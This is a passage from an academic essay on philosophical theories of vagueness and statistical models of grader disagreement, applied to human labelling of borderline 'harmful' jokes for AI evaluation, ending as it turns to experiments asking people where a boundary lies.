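Borel proposed describing vague words with statistics. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates his idea with thresholds for "tall" that follow a bell curve, with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. About 16% of the thresholds are at or below 175 cm, half at or below 180 cm, and 84% at or below 185 cm. The chance that a speaker calls a man tall therefore rises smoothly with his height, even though each speaker applies an exact threshold. In the same way, graders whose thresholds had a mean of 10 would split evenly on joke 10.

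An epistemicist could accept this curve and say it shows how people's guesses scatter around a hidden boundary. Threshold theorists add that many of these thresholds are equally correct. The philosopher Diana Raffman has defended this kind of permissible disagreement, and argues that nobody is ever obliged to call something a borderline case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her evidence includes a minority of fluent speakers who draw a sharp line between yellow and orange.

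Bayesian models explain how a word with no agreed threshold can still carry information. They treat "tall" as meaning "taller than t", where t is left open. Hearing that Safia is taller than 173 cm rules out every height up to that figure, while hearing that she is tall makes greater heights more probable.

A simplified model of this kind also works for labels. Suppose an engineer knows that a grader has read one of the 21 jokes, each with a probability of 4.8%, and that her threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 8 to 14. If she labels the joke "harmful", he learns something about the joke without learning her exact threshold. The probability that she read joke 20 rises to 10%, while the probability falls to 4.3% for joke 10 and 1.4% for joke 8.

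An epistemicist who thinks t is a hidden fact could use the same mathematics. On a fuzzy-boundary reading, the probabilities describe what the grader might permissibly mean.

### What a score of 0.5 could mean

Suppose an automated grader gives joke 10 a score of 0.5 for "harmful". The number could mean at least four things.

| Reading | What 0.5 means | Value of "harmful and not harmful" |
|---|---|---|
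| Epistemic account | There is an even chance that joke 10 is past the hidden boundary | 0 |
| Degree theory | It is half true that joke 10 is harmful, even when all the facts are in | 0.5 |
| Supervaluationism | Joke 10 is harmful on half of the permitted thresholds | 0 |
| Threshold account | Half of competent speakers would call joke 10 harmful | 0, if each speaker keeps to one threshold |

Supervaluationism doesn't strictly need such a number, since "joke 10 is harmful" lacks a truth value whether half or one tenth of the permitted thresholds make it true. If the permitted thresholds run from 8 to 14, three of the seven, or 43%, make it true, but calling the statement 43% true would add a theory of degrees of truth to Fine's account.

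A score can also mix doubts about the word with doubts about the facts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a judgement such as "Safia is tall" usually involves uncertainty about both her height and the threshold for being tall. Similarly, learning more about Martin would reduce only the doubt about how he will take the joke, not the doubt about the word.

### Two graders who split

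Suppose Ana labels joke 10 harmful and Ben labels it not harmful. Both have read the policy, and they agree about what the joke would do to Martin. On the epistemic account, one of them is wrong, though perhaps not to blame. On a threshold account, Ana's threshold may be 9 and Ben's 12, and neither is wrong if both thresholds are consistent with the meaning of "harmful".

The other fuzzy-boundary accounts are less favourable to graders who disagree. A degree theorist would say that each label is half true. A strict supervaluationist would say that neither label is true, so neither grader should have asserted theirs. MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, objects that this would forbid speakers from asserting either answer in borderline cases. The supervaluationist could reply that a label is not a sincere assertion when the format doesn't let graders decline to answer.

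Permissible disagreement has limits. Ana would be wrong to label joke 3 harmful. She would also be wrong to label joke 10 harmful and joke 11 not harmful by the same standard, because no threshold yields that pair of labels.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that speakers have this freedom even about borderline cases, for the same reason that the professor in its example hedges about Martha. If you concede that your ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", you are not free to believe that it is seaworthy. On this view, Ana and Ben should both become agnostic once they realise that joke 10 is borderline. But the ferry example is persuasive partly because of doubts about how the ferry would behave in a storm, which is a question of fact. If engineers had answered every such question and the only doubt left was whether the word "seaworthy" applied, it would be much less obvious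 that calling the ferry seaworthy was rash.

### Borderline cases without ignorance

Dorr (2003) argues in *Vagueness Without Ignorance* that people hesitate over borderline cases without being ignorant of anything. Suppose you can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full, and somebody who can't see it asks whether it is pretty full. "Yes" would make her expect more water than there is, and "no" would make her expect less, so you avoid both. "I don't know" would also mislead her, because she would conclude that you couldn't see the glass well. It would be the right answer if she had asked whether the glass was at least 65% full, because you can't tell that from what you see.

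Dorr uses a story about two explorers looking separately for fruit trees to show how such a practice could arise. When one finds a tree, she hoots if it has a lot of fruit and yelps if it has little. She knows exactly how much fruit there is, but a middling tree leaves her with a hard choice, since either noise may mislead her partner. Now suppose he can see that she has found a tree, but not how much fruit it has. She can stay silent when the tree is middling, and he will come to understand what her silence means. Graders who are forced to choose between two labels are like the explorer when she has to hoot or yelp, and their choices may mislead an evaluator who sees only the labels. A "borderline" label would serve the same purpose as her silence.

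The main obstacle to Dorr's view is the common belief that nobody can know the answer in a borderline case. Under classical logic, joke 10 is either harmful or not harmful. If nobody can know which, then we are ignorant of a truth about joke 10, which Dorr's view denies.

Dorr keeps the assumption, though many fuzzy-boundary theorists would give it up to avoid this conclusion. He points out that we happily say every star with a surface temperature between 3,000 and 5,000 kelvins is red or orange. Arcturus is such a star, so it must be red or orange, even if its colour is borderline. He thinks we are reluctant to say so only because it invites the question "Which is it?", which we don't want to answer.

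Dorr instead rejects the belief that borderline answers are unknowable. On his view, if it is unsettled whether joke 10 is harmful, it can also be unsettled whether a grader who has read it knows that it is harmful. He argues that the alternative is absurd, because we would have to say seriously that a two-thirds-full glass either is or isn't pretty full but that no human being can know which. Epistemicists say exactly that, and Dorr admits that his argument will not convince them. His account of why we hesitate is more persuasive, and it explains why "I don't know" can be a misleading label for an output whose effects a grader fully understands.

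Dorr also tentatively suggests that the conventions of English permit both "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the glass is pretty full. "Yes, it's about two-thirds full" and "No, it's about two-thirds full" both sound more or less acceptable. A speaker still can't say that the glass is both pretty full and not pretty full, since giving one answer may change what she can properly say next.

### Labels as proposals

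MacFarlane goes further and denies that "joke 10 is harmful" simply describes joke 10. He models his view on the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theory that someone who says "I ought to pack now" expresses a plan to pack rather than reporting a fact. MacFarlane imagines a new worker at an apple-sorting plant. The apples pass on a belt marked in millimetres, so the worker can already see how big each one is. When the supervisor says "That's a large one", the worker learns nothing about the apple's size. The supervisor is proposing a plan to count apples of that size and above as large, and the worker adopts it.

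MacFarlane (2020) works this out for "tall" in his lectures, *Indeterminacy as Indecision*. He represents what a group accepts as a set of pairs (w, h), where w is a complete way the world might be and h is a complete plan that sets an exact threshold for every word like "tall". Someone who asserts "Richard is tall" proposes to discard every pair in which Richard's height in w is below the threshold for "tall" in h.

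The effect of saying "Richard is tall" depends on what the group already accepts. If everyone knows that Richard is 189 cm tall, the speaker is proposing a threshold no higher than 189 cm. If the group has already fixed the threshold at 189 cm, the speaker is informing the others that Richard is at least that tall. If the group has settled neither his height nor the threshold, the assertion means only that the threshold is no higher than his height, so anyone who later learns that Richard is 192 cm tall must reject thresholds above 192 cm.

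Labels could work the same way at a training session. Suppose the graders' plan leaves open thresholds from 8 to 14. If they accept Ana's claim that joke 10 is harmful, only thresholds 8, 9 and 10 remain open. If Ben rejects Ana's label, they have a real disagreement about where to draw the line.

This also gives MacFarlane a practical explanation of why a difference of one phrase never seems to matter. People should usually reject a proposal to draw the line between two nearly identical items, because it gives up flexibility for no good reason. A college admissions office, for example, would be unwise to fix an exact cutoff before reading all the applications. A sharp line can be sensible when people must classify every item consistently and have workable criteria from the start. Evaluators often need such consistency, but policy writers have a reason to leave some cases open because new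 kinds of output keep appearing.

MacFarlane's account fits training sessions better than ordinary labelling, in which graders work alone and never find out whether anyone accepted their proposals. Buchanan rejects the account more broadly in *Underspecification and Communication*, arguing that, despite its virtues, it fails to explain how people communicate with vague language.

### Do the sharp lines come back?

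Epistemicists point out that a permitted range from 8 to 14 has sharp edges of its own, and that it makes joke 14 the first that is definitely harmful. Bolton (2018) explains in *Higher-Order Vagueness* how the paradox returns. One phrase seems too small a change to make the difference between a joke that is definitely harmful and one that is not. But joke 20 is definitely harmful, so working back in twenty small steps, we conclude that joke 0 is too. If we add a class of borderline cases of "definitely harmful", we can restate the paradox for the edge of that class.

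Degree theories seem to make the problem of sharp boundaries worse, since they draw a line between every degree and the next higher ones. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury remarked that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Threshold accounts can describe how speakers vary without an exact list of thresholds, because the spread of speakers' thresholds is an ordinary statistical fact. But they do need to say which speakers are competent and which thresholds are permissible, and "competent" and "permissible" are both vague.

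One reply is that "permitted" is itself vague. Fine thinks that most vague words in ordinary language have borderline borderline cases, and he extends his theory to cover them. It may then be unsettled whether 7 is a permitted threshold, and also unsettled whether that question is unsettled. Critics answer that adding any finite number of layers of vagueness still leaves a sharp line at the last layer.

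Degree theorists can say that their numbers are only a model. A polygon with many straight sides can represent a circle well, although the circle has no straight sides. Similarly, 0.5 might usefully represent the status of joke 10 even if nothing about the joke makes 0.5 right and 0.51 wrong. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves open what the degrees stand for and means that nobody should attach importance to small differences between them.

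Other philosophers deny that higher-order vagueness exists. They observe that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people also avoid repeating "million" or "know", because the results are confusing, though meaningful. Susanne Bobzien sorts the cases into just three classes, but Bolton argues that her theory is implausible and perhaps inconsistent.

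On Bolton's own account of vagueness, competent speakers won't necessarily agree on where a vague word applies, where it doesn't and where some other response is appropriate. He argues that a correct theory of the word's meaning would therefore have to avoid sorting every case into those three classes, and concludes that no theory of the meaning of vague words can be strictly correct, though one could still be good enough to use. For an evaluator, the range from 8 to 14 would then be a working assumption that she could revise, and no exact fact about "harmful" would determine it.

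MacFarlane accepts that some boundaries are unknown but distinguishes harmless ones from mysterious ones. Suppose the supervisor holds up an apple and says "This is a small one", and nobody knows its exact size. If it measures 58 mm, the line between apples that are settled as small and the rest is at 58 mm. We didn't know where the line was, but we can easily explain how it got there. MacFarlane objects only to boundaries that would stay hidden even if we knew everything about the apples, the speakers' intentions and what they had said.

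This reply is the most useful one for graders who record their rulings. If they have agreed that joke 14 is harmful and joke 7 is not, the settled cases end at those jokes because the graders stopped ruling there. The reply helps less with the ordinary meaning of "harmful", because most people who use the word have never agreed on any example.

### Is "harmful" like "tall"?

Most of the standard examples in this debate are words for size, colour or amount, and it is an open question whether evaluative words behave the same way. "Harmful", unlike "tall", combines several dimensions. Bowker (2022), introducing a collection of papers on indeterminacy, asks, but does not settle, whether underdetermination in ethics is the same kind of thing as in science.

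MacFarlane's theory treats words like "large" much like "ought", since he borrowed its main idea from Gibbard's theory of "ought". If Gibbard is right, even "that apple is large" is a disguised normative claim, though MacFarlane doesn't commit himself to this. Williams (2016), in an essay also titled *Vagueness as Indecision*, examines whether uncertainty about borderline cases of "red", "large", "tall" and "good" is always uncertainty about how to treat them. He relates this to how to evaluate plans for using a word, and he considers words that are contested or normatively defective.

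People have more reason to evaluate plans for using "harmful" than plans for using "large". Nobody at the sorting plant has much reason to object if the supervisor moves the line for large apples by a millimetre. But people have moral reasons to object if a threshold of 14 lets through a joke that humiliates Martin, or if a threshold of 8 blocks jokes his colleagues would enjoy together. So Ana and Ben could agree that "harmful" permits both of their thresholds and still argue about which one the policy should adopt.

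## What each account predicts about grades on near-identical outputs

The epistemic account and the fuzzy-boundary accounts are claims about the word "harmful", and none of them predicts grades by itself. Suppose the joke series has a hidden boundary at joke 10. Graders who cannot locate it might guess, which would scatter their labels on the middle jokes. But if their instructions told them to mark every doubtful joke as harmful, they might agree perfectly on jokes 8 to 13. Both outcomes are just as possible if the series has no sharp boundary.

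To get predictions, we have to add a hypothesis about how accurately the graders read a joke, where each of them puts her threshold, and whether that threshold stays fixed. The two models below do this in the simplest way. They are illustrations for the joke series, and their numbers are round figures rather than estimates from data.

### Two models of the same disagreement

In model 1, every grader applies the same boundary, at joke 10, but misjudges how nasty each joke is. Each grader's errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of her readings fall within two places of the joke's real position. She makes a new error each time she reads a joke, so she might place joke 11 at 9.6 and label it not harmful, then place it at 12.3 a week later and label it harmful.

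In model 2, graders read every joke exactly but have different fixed thresholds, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A grader with a threshold of 9.6 always labels joke 11 harmful, and a grader with a threshold of 12.3 never does.

Model 1 fits naturally with the epistemic account. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe an observer deciding whether a faint signal is present. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* explains that the same stimulus produces a slightly different internal value each time, and the observer answers "present" when that value exceeds a criterion. In *Vagueness, uncertainty and degrees of clarity*, Égré and Bonnay (2010) compare Williamson's margins for error with other models of imprecise knowledge and propose degrees of clarity inspired by signal detection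 theory. Model 2 is closer to Borel's picture of speakers who draw the line in different places.

The two models nevertheless predict the same share of "harmful" labels for every joke. In model 1, a grader reads joke x as x + e, where e is her error, and labels it harmful if x + e is at least 10. In model 2, she labels it harmful if her threshold is no higher than x. Both probabilities work out as

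share of "harmful" labels for joke x = Φ((x − 10) ÷ 2)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The formula gives 31% for joke 9, 50% for joke 10, 69% for joke 11 and 84% for joke 12. Two randomly selected graders disagree about joke 11 if the first says "harmful" and the second doesn't, or the other way round, which has a probability of 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or 43%. That figure is also the same in both models.

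An evaluator who collects one label per grader on joke 11 therefore cannot tell which model is right, even with a thousand more graders. The same problem arises without the bell curve. *Grounding a Pragmatic Theory of Vagueness on Experimental Data* (Van Rooij and Kochari, 2019) discusses Weber's law. Under this law, our ability to tell two magnitudes apart depends on their ratio, so a fixed difference is harder to notice between large magnitudes than between small ones. If nastiness worked like that, errors would grow towards the cruel end of the series and the curve would be lopsided. But a lopsided spread of thresholds could produce the same curve in model 2.

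Psychologists who design tests have the same difficulty. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, imagine John, who has a probability of 0.70 of answering a test item correctly. On one interpretation, the probability describes John himself, who would sometimes get the item right and sometimes wrong. On the other, 70% of people with John's level of intelligence are certain to answer correctly and the other 30% are certain to answer incorrectly. Both interpretations give the same proportion of correct answers.

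### Regrading and order reversals

The models part as soon as the same grader labels joke 11 twice. Write p for the probability of "harmful" and q for the probability of "not harmful". In model 1 the two labels are independent, so they match with probability

p² + q² = 0.69² + 0.31² ≈ 0.57

In model 2, a grader always gives near-identical outputs the same grade, so all the disagreement is between graders. In model 1, a grader agrees with herself no more often than with a colleague.

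Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) use this formula as a baseline in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, a study of how consistently people classify things. When they asked one group whether chess is a sport, 58% of the answers were "no". If each answer had been a fresh draw, about 51% of participants would have answered the same way two weeks later, but 83% did. Most of the disagreement about chess was therefore stable, though some people changed their answers.

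That result falls between the two models, as one would expect if graders both misread items and hold different thresholds. Researchers on perception separate such sources by showing people the same items twice. In *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, a study of depth perception, the correlation between the two passes equals the repeatable part's share of the total variance. Suppose we write r for the stable share of the variance among graders. For joke 10, which sits exactly at the centre of both models, the chance that a grader repeats her label is then

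½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. This gives 50% if none of the variance is stable, 67% if half of it is, and 100% if all of it is. A similar calculation for chess suggests that roughly 85% of the variance was stable, though one item and a few dozen people can't support a precise figure. The stable part need not consist of thresholds, either. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, points out that chess has a national governing body, as sports do, but involves no physical exertion. Two people could weigh those features differently for years.

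Graders may remember their first label when they regrade an output, which would make them look more consistent than they are and so favour model 2. Borsboom and colleagues note that a true test of whether the probability lies within the person would require brainwashing them between answers. Hampton and colleagues checked for the effect of memory in another of their experiments. Of the 32 participants, 13 admitted trying to recall their earlier answers, but this made no significant difference to their consistency.

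Order reversals can distinguish the two models without anyone grading the same joke twice. A reversal occurs when a grader calls joke 10 harmful but calls joke 11, the more harmful of the two, not harmful. In model 1, she calls joke 10 harmful with probability 0.50 and joke 11 not harmful with probability 0.31. Because the errors are independent, she does both in about 15% of gradings. In model 2, she never does both, because a threshold low enough for her to call joke 10 harmful is also low enough for joke 11.

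| One grader's labels for the pair | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 35% | 50% |
| Only joke 11 harmful | 35% | 19% |
| Only joke 10 harmful (order reversal) | 15% | 0% |
| Neither harmful | 15% | 31% |

The same person has to label both jokes. If Ana labels joke 10 and Ben labels joke 11, the milder joke gets the harsher label 15% of the time in either model, because Ana's threshold may be lower than Ben's. Anyone who finds reversals should check who supplied the labels before concluding that the graders are careless.

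Reversals should also become rarer as the jokes get further apart. In model 1, a grader calls joke 8 harmful and joke 12 not harmful only 2.5% of the time. If she labels all 21 jokes once, the model predicts an average of 0.7 reversals between neighbours, nearly all in the middle of the series. The evaluator would have to shuffle the jokes among unrelated outputs, since a grader who sees them in order will notice the pattern and may choose a cutoff and apply it consistently.

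The two models also predict different amounts of variation in graders' overall harm rates. In model 1, fresh errors partly cancel out over 21 jokes, so individual graders' harm rates have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points around an average of 50%. In model 2, the standard deviation is about 10 points because a low threshold affects every joke in the same direction. When a single grader labels a whole test set, stable thresholds can therefore distort the harm rate more than careless reading does.

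Finally, the evaluator could ask a grader which of the two jokes is worse. Model 1 predicts that she picks joke 11 only 64% of the time if she compares two separate readings, each with its own error, while model 2 predicts that she always picks it. But people may compare two items side by side much more accurately than they judge either alone, so success at this task would not rule out errors in ordinary grading.

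An experiment by van Rooij and Kochari suggests that people can disagree about whether a vague word applies even when they see the facts correctly. Their 24 participants looked at pictures of four objects and judged sentences about one of them. When that object was only as large as the largest of the others, nobody accepted that it was bigger than the rest, so they evidently hadn't misjudged the relative sizes. But they accepted that it was "big", "tall" or the like in 37% of trials. We can't tell from this result whether each participant would have given the same answer the next day.

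### Why these results leave the philosophical question open

If an evaluator runs these tests and finds perfect consistency and no reversals, as in model 2, an epistemicist can still say that there is a hidden boundary and that graders hold stable but mistaken beliefs about where it lies. For example, the boundary might be at joke 10, while Ana believes it is at joke 9 and Ben believes it is at joke 12. They would disagree about jokes 9, 10 and 11 for as long as they held those beliefs, but each would grade consistently.

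A fuzzy-boundary theorist can explain the opposite result just as easily by letting one person's threshold vary. In model 1, a grader says "harmful" if x + e is at least 10. Equivalently, x is at least 10 − e, which describes someone who reads every joke exactly but applies a slightly different threshold each time. The two descriptions predict the same labels on every joke, including the same reversals.

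*Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics*, a study of hearing in ferrets, notes that signal detection theory doesn't distinguish a noisy perception from a variable criterion. The ferrets' responses depended partly on previous trials, and researchers have explained such effects as shifts in the criterion between trials. The model of human categorisation that Hampton and colleagues use allows both the perception and the criterion to vary.

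A grader's threshold could also drift more slowly. If it changes overnight but holds steady during a session, she will produce no reversals within a session, but she will repeat yesterday's label for joke 11 only 57% of the time. A change in how she reads the jokes could produce the same pattern, because a bad mood might make every joke look three places nastier for a day. An evaluator can learn from such data how long the variation lasts, but not whether the grader's reading or her threshold changed.

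A drifting threshold also changes what is wrong with a reversal. If there is a hidden boundary, a grader who calls joke 10 harmful and joke 11 not harmful must have mislabelled at least one of them. But if her threshold moved from 10 to 12 between the two jokes, and the policy permits both thresholds, each label was permissible when she gave it. Her mistake was changing her threshold during a task that required a constant one.

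In some kinds of grading, evaluators can separate how well a grader tells cases apart from how readily she raises the alarm. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) does this for a model that assesses damaged buildings from images, with red meaning unsafe. Its measure of discrimination is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is the share of truly red buildings that the model labels red, F is the share of other buildings that it labels red, and Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. A separate quantity, the criterion, describes how much evidence the model needs before it says "red". The distinction matters because a model that has merely become readier to say "red" can gain accuracy on a benchmark with many red cases without telling buildings apart any better.

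But calculating H and F requires a correct label for each item. Both sides in the philosophical dispute can supply one for jokes 0 to 7 and 14 to 20. Anyone who includes jokes 8 to 13 when calculating d′ assumes that those jokes have correct labels and that she knows what they are. The grades also can't show that an agreed boundary is the right one. If the real boundary were at joke 13 and every grader in model 1 aimed at joke 10, the labels would be the same as if the real boundary were at joke 10.

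### Tests that come closer

Researchers can learn more by changing which answers graders may give, what graders know, or how they learned to apply the policy. Each change tests only some versions of the two accounts.

Hampton and colleagues tested whether "unsure" is a stable answer. If asked whether Margaret Thatcher used an electric toothbrush, most of us find nothing relevant in memory, can say at once that we don't know, and would say so again next week. If the grader answers "unsure" to joke 11 because she recognises a similar gap in her knowledge, her answer should be equally stable. But she may instead be comparing a fluctuating impression of the joke with two cut-offs, one for "definitely harmful" and one for "definitely not". With cut-offs at 12 and 8 in model 1, she has a 62% chance of answering "unsure" each time she grades joke 11, whatever she answered before.

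Hampton and colleagues found that people repeated "unsure" answers much more reliably about facts than about membership of everyday categories. They conclude that anyone who explains fuzzy categories by ignorance must also explain why people seem unaware of that ignorance. This is a problem for an epistemicist who thinks that graders can recognise a borderline case. It is less of a problem for Williamson, who holds that the edges of the borderline region are unknowable too. He can expect graders to waver about whether joke 8 or joke 13 is borderline, though wavering in the middle of the region would be harder to explain.

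Unstable answers are also a problem for some fuzzy-boundary accounts. Hampton and colleagues use their result to argue against a treatment based on Fine's supervaluationism, which they say requires the edges of the vague region to be less vague than the original line. A threshold theorist who thinks nobody is ever obliged to call a case borderline doesn't need to explain the instability. The wording of the option may also matter. If Dorr is right that "I don't know" suggests missing information, graders who understand joke 11 perfectly may avoid "unsure" but use "borderline" consistently, so the two words are worth testing on separate groups.

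The next two designs are proposals, and their predictions come from the accounts and the models rather than from experimental results.

The first would test whether added facts reduce disagreement between graders. Half the graders would label the jokes as before, and the other half would also receive a page about Martin, the team and how he reacted to earlier jokes. If the page cut the standard deviation of the errors in model 1 from 2 to 1, disagreement between two graders about joke 11 would fall from 43% to 27%. In model 2 the graders had no errors to correct, so reading the jokes more accurately cannot reduce their disagreement.

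The result would be easy to misread, because facts can also change how harmful a joke is. If the page includes the fact that Martin went home in tears after a similar joke, every version may become three places worse. Joke 11 would then be where joke 14 used to be, 98% of graders would call it harmful, and disagreement would fall to about 4% even in model 2. The evaluator therefore needs labels for the whole series to distinguish these effects. The curve from "not harmful" to "harmful" becomes steeper if the facts reduced errors, but keeps its shape and shifts towards the milder end if they only made the jokes worse.

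This test bears mainly on the version of the epistemic account in which outcomes fix the boundary. If that version is right, enough evidence about outcomes should eventually lead competent graders to draw the same line. Williamson, Sorensen and fuzzy-boundary theorists all expect disagreement to persist. If it does, the evaluator can rule out missing facts as its main cause but cannot choose between Williamson and his opponents. If moral facts fix the boundary, the test would have graders argue rather than give them more information. But graders who argue also influence one another, so their agreement might be a compromise.

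The second proposal would test whether graders discover an existing boundary or create one. An evaluator would randomly divide new graders into three groups. Two would receive different clarifications of the same policy, both consistent with its text, and the third would receive none. One group might learn that doubts about a colleague's competence count as ridicule, and another that a joke counts only if it invites people to look down on the colleague. All three groups would then label jokes that their training had not covered.

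Suppose the first group draws its line at joke 9 and the second at joke 12. Members of each group agree with one another, but the groups give opposite labels to jokes 9, 10 and 11, and their harm rates for the series are 57% and 43%. If both lines stay where they are for months as the groups gain experience, this suggests that training created the lines. If both groups drift back to the same line, this suggests a common standard that the clarifications had temporarily obscured.

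The evaluator should ask whether each joke violates the policy and, separately, whether it is harmful in the ordinary sense. Graders who have merely learned to follow an instruction might give different answers to the first question but the same answer to the second. We would learn much about the word "harmful" only from a lasting difference in answers to the second question.

Separate lines would be most awkward for someone who thinks outcomes or moral facts fix the boundary. These are the same for both groups, so she would have to say that at least one group is consistently wrong. If the policy's author fixes the boundary, separate lines are unsurprising, because the two clarifications amount to two policies. Williamson could also accept separate lines, because on his view two groups whose usage differs enough may each have their own sharp boundary.

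Hampton challenges that last reply by asking whether Scottish and New Zealand speakers of English share one exact boundary for "tall". If they do, but use the word differently, an epistemicist must explain why a whole culture systematically gets it wrong. If they don't, the same question arises for smaller and smaller groups until each person has a private boundary. An epistemicist can avoid this last conclusion by saying that individuals defer to their community's usage. But she then has to say which community the graders belong to, and whether a week of training is enough to create a new one.

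If the groups drew separate lines, MacFarlane's account would fit best among the fuzzy-boundary accounts, because he thinks speakers settle on a plan for using a word. A supervaluationist could say that each clarification removed some of the permitted thresholds. A degree theory makes no prediction without a rule for how graders turn a degree into a label. If the groups kept returning to a common line, theorists who permit several thresholds would find this hardest to explain, because graders free to draw the line in several places would have little reason to prefer the same one. These theorists could answer that the groups shared habits from outside training, and the untrained group would help to test this.

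### What majority voting hides

Evaluators seldom see any of these patterns, because they usually keep only the majority label. Suppose five graders label joke 11. Each says "harmful" with a probability p of 0.69, and the majority says so if at least three of them do. The probability is

10p³q² + 5p⁴q + p⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.35 + 0.16 ≈ 0.83

The panel labels joke 11 harmful 83% of the time, compared with 69% for a single grader. A panel of three, as in AILuminate's human labelling, does so 77% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so more than 99.9% of the time.

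On the other side of joke 10, voting makes a "harmful" label less likely. A panel of five calls joke 9 harmful 17% of the time, compared with 31% for one grader. The curve for the series becomes steeper, as if it came from a single grader whose errors had a standard deviation of about 1.1 instead of 2. In model 1 that impression is partly right, because independent errors cancel and the panel comes closer to the boundary everyone is aiming for. In model 2 nobody made an error, and the curve is steeper only because the middle threshold varies less from panel to panel than individual thresholds do from grader to grader.

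As panels grow, the majority labels in both models approach a clean step at joke 10, which an evaluator could mistake for the boundary of "harmful" even in model 2. She could catch this mistake by checking the individual votes, since a panel of five is unanimous on joke 11 only 16% of the time. Asking the same panel to vote again would also help her tell the models apart, because it repeats its majority label for joke 11 about 71% of the time in model 1 and always in model 2. But if a different panel votes the second time, the two majorities agree about 71% of the time in both models, so the second vote doesn't help. To tell the models apart, she needs to know which grader gave each label, and a list of gold labels doesn't include that information.

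## Experiments on how people classify borderline cases

Psychologists who study ordinary vague words usually record who gave each answer, and some ask the same people again later. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) did both in *Natural categories*. They gave people lists of candidates for everyday categories such as fruit, sport and vehicle, asked whether each one belonged, and had the same people repeat the task some weeks later.

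Hampton and colleagues summarise experiments in which people judged whether items belonged to a category. The share who said yes ran smoothly from 0 to 1 across the items, with no break between members and non-members. Individuals also tended to change their answers on the same items that people disagreed about. For example, people disagreed about whether an olive is a fruit, and many had no consistent opinion themselves.

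People with fixed thresholds and exact impressions would never have changed an answer. If a person's threshold or impressions vary slightly, her answers will change only for items close to her threshold. Items close to many people's thresholds are also the ones people disagree about. This holds whether or not "fruit" has a hidden boundary.

Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed people's answers about whether items belonged to a category. The answers mostly followed a threshold curve, with more people saying yes to items that were more typical of the category. Some items departed from the curve, partly because people didn't know them well.

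A single curve can hide two kinds of disagreement. If people differ only in their cut-offs, anyone who counts chess as a sport will also count every activity that is more sport-like. If one person counts chess but not hiking, and another counts hiking but not chess, they are using different criteria, perhaps competition for the first and physical effort for the second. If graders disagree about harm in this way, each labelling as harmful something the other doesn't, they probably weigh kinds of harm differently, and asking them all to be stricter won't make them agree.

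### Does an "unsure" option make people more consistent?

In four experiments, Hampton and colleagues found that people repeat "unsure" more reliably about facts than about categories. They mainly tested whether the option to answer "unsure" makes people more consistent, since someone who knows that she doesn't know whether an olive is a fruit can say so both times she is asked, instead of guessing.

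In the first experiment, 32 students judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. Fifty statements were about category membership, 50 about general knowledge and 50 about the students' own lives. Half the students had to choose "true" or "false". The other half could choose "100% sure it's true", "100% sure it's false" or "Not 100% sure either way", and were told not to worry about using the middle option too much.

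The second experiment was larger and tested only categories. It used 132 items, and 62 students completed both tests, which were two weeks apart. The third experiment used the same design as the first, with 44 students, and compared general knowledge with personal beliefs and aspirations.

People have more ways to change their answer when there are three options, so a raw comparison would be unfair. The researchers therefore merged "unsure" with each of the other two answers in turn and averaged the two consistency rates. The table's consistency figures for experiment 3 come from applying this method to the paper's rounded percentages.

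| Statements | Consistency with two options | Consistency with "unsure" added | "Unsure" answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories (experiment 1) | 82% | 81% | 54% |
| General knowledge (experiment 1) | 82% | 90% | 81% |
| Own life (experiment 1) | 88% | 86% | 53% |
| Categories (experiment 2) | 83.2% | 83.6% | 54% |
| General knowledge (experiment 3) | 81% | 92% | 91% |
| Beliefs (experiment 3) | 91% | 88% | 77% |
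| Aspirations (experiment 3) | 91% | 88% | 58% |

The extra option helped only with general knowledge. Hampton and colleagues estimate that the second experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points for categories, so they are unlikely to have missed a useful benefit. In the first experiment, 7% of the answers about categories went from "100% sure" on one side to "100% sure" on the other within a week, compared with 3% for general knowledge. A fourth experiment, with 40 students and a four-point scale, showed the same contrast between general knowledge and categories.

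The researchers compare the task to a jury's. A criminal jury in England convicts only if the evidence proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil case goes to the side with the better argument. The criminal standard is higher, but jurors find it just as hard to decide whether the evidence meets it. Similarly, someone who asks herself whether an olive is *definitely* a fruit raises her cut-off, but her impression of olives doesn't become any steadier. By contrast, a gap in general knowledge, like the one about Thatcher's toothbrush, stays the same from week to week.

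These results are awkward for anyone who treats borderline cases as known ignorance. An epistemicist can answer, as Williamson does, that the edges of the borderline region are unknowable too. The first experiment supports another good reply, that people's uncertainty can be unstable even when there is a definite fact. Statements such as "I have bought a lottery ticket at least once" are true or false whatever the participant remembers. Yet the "unsure" option didn't help with statements about people's own lives either, and people repeated only 53% of their "unsure" answers about them.

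General knowledge may also be the wrong comparison. On Williamson's account, a grader who reads joke 11 is more like someone estimating the size of a crowd by eye than someone asked about an unfamiliar subject. She has plenty of evidence, but not enough to know the answer. Hampton and colleagues themselves suggest that people's "don't know" answers are less stable when they have weighed some relevant information, as when someone who half-remembers her geography wonders whether Kiev is in Ukraine.

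If the epistemicist is right that borderline cases involve this unstable kind of ignorance, evaluators have a problem, because graders who flag doubtful outputs will flag a partly different set each week.

### Asking people where the boundary is

A more direct approach is to ask people where the boundary is. Bonini, Osherson, Williamson and a colleague (1999) did this in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* and defended a psychological version of the view that vagueness is ignorance.

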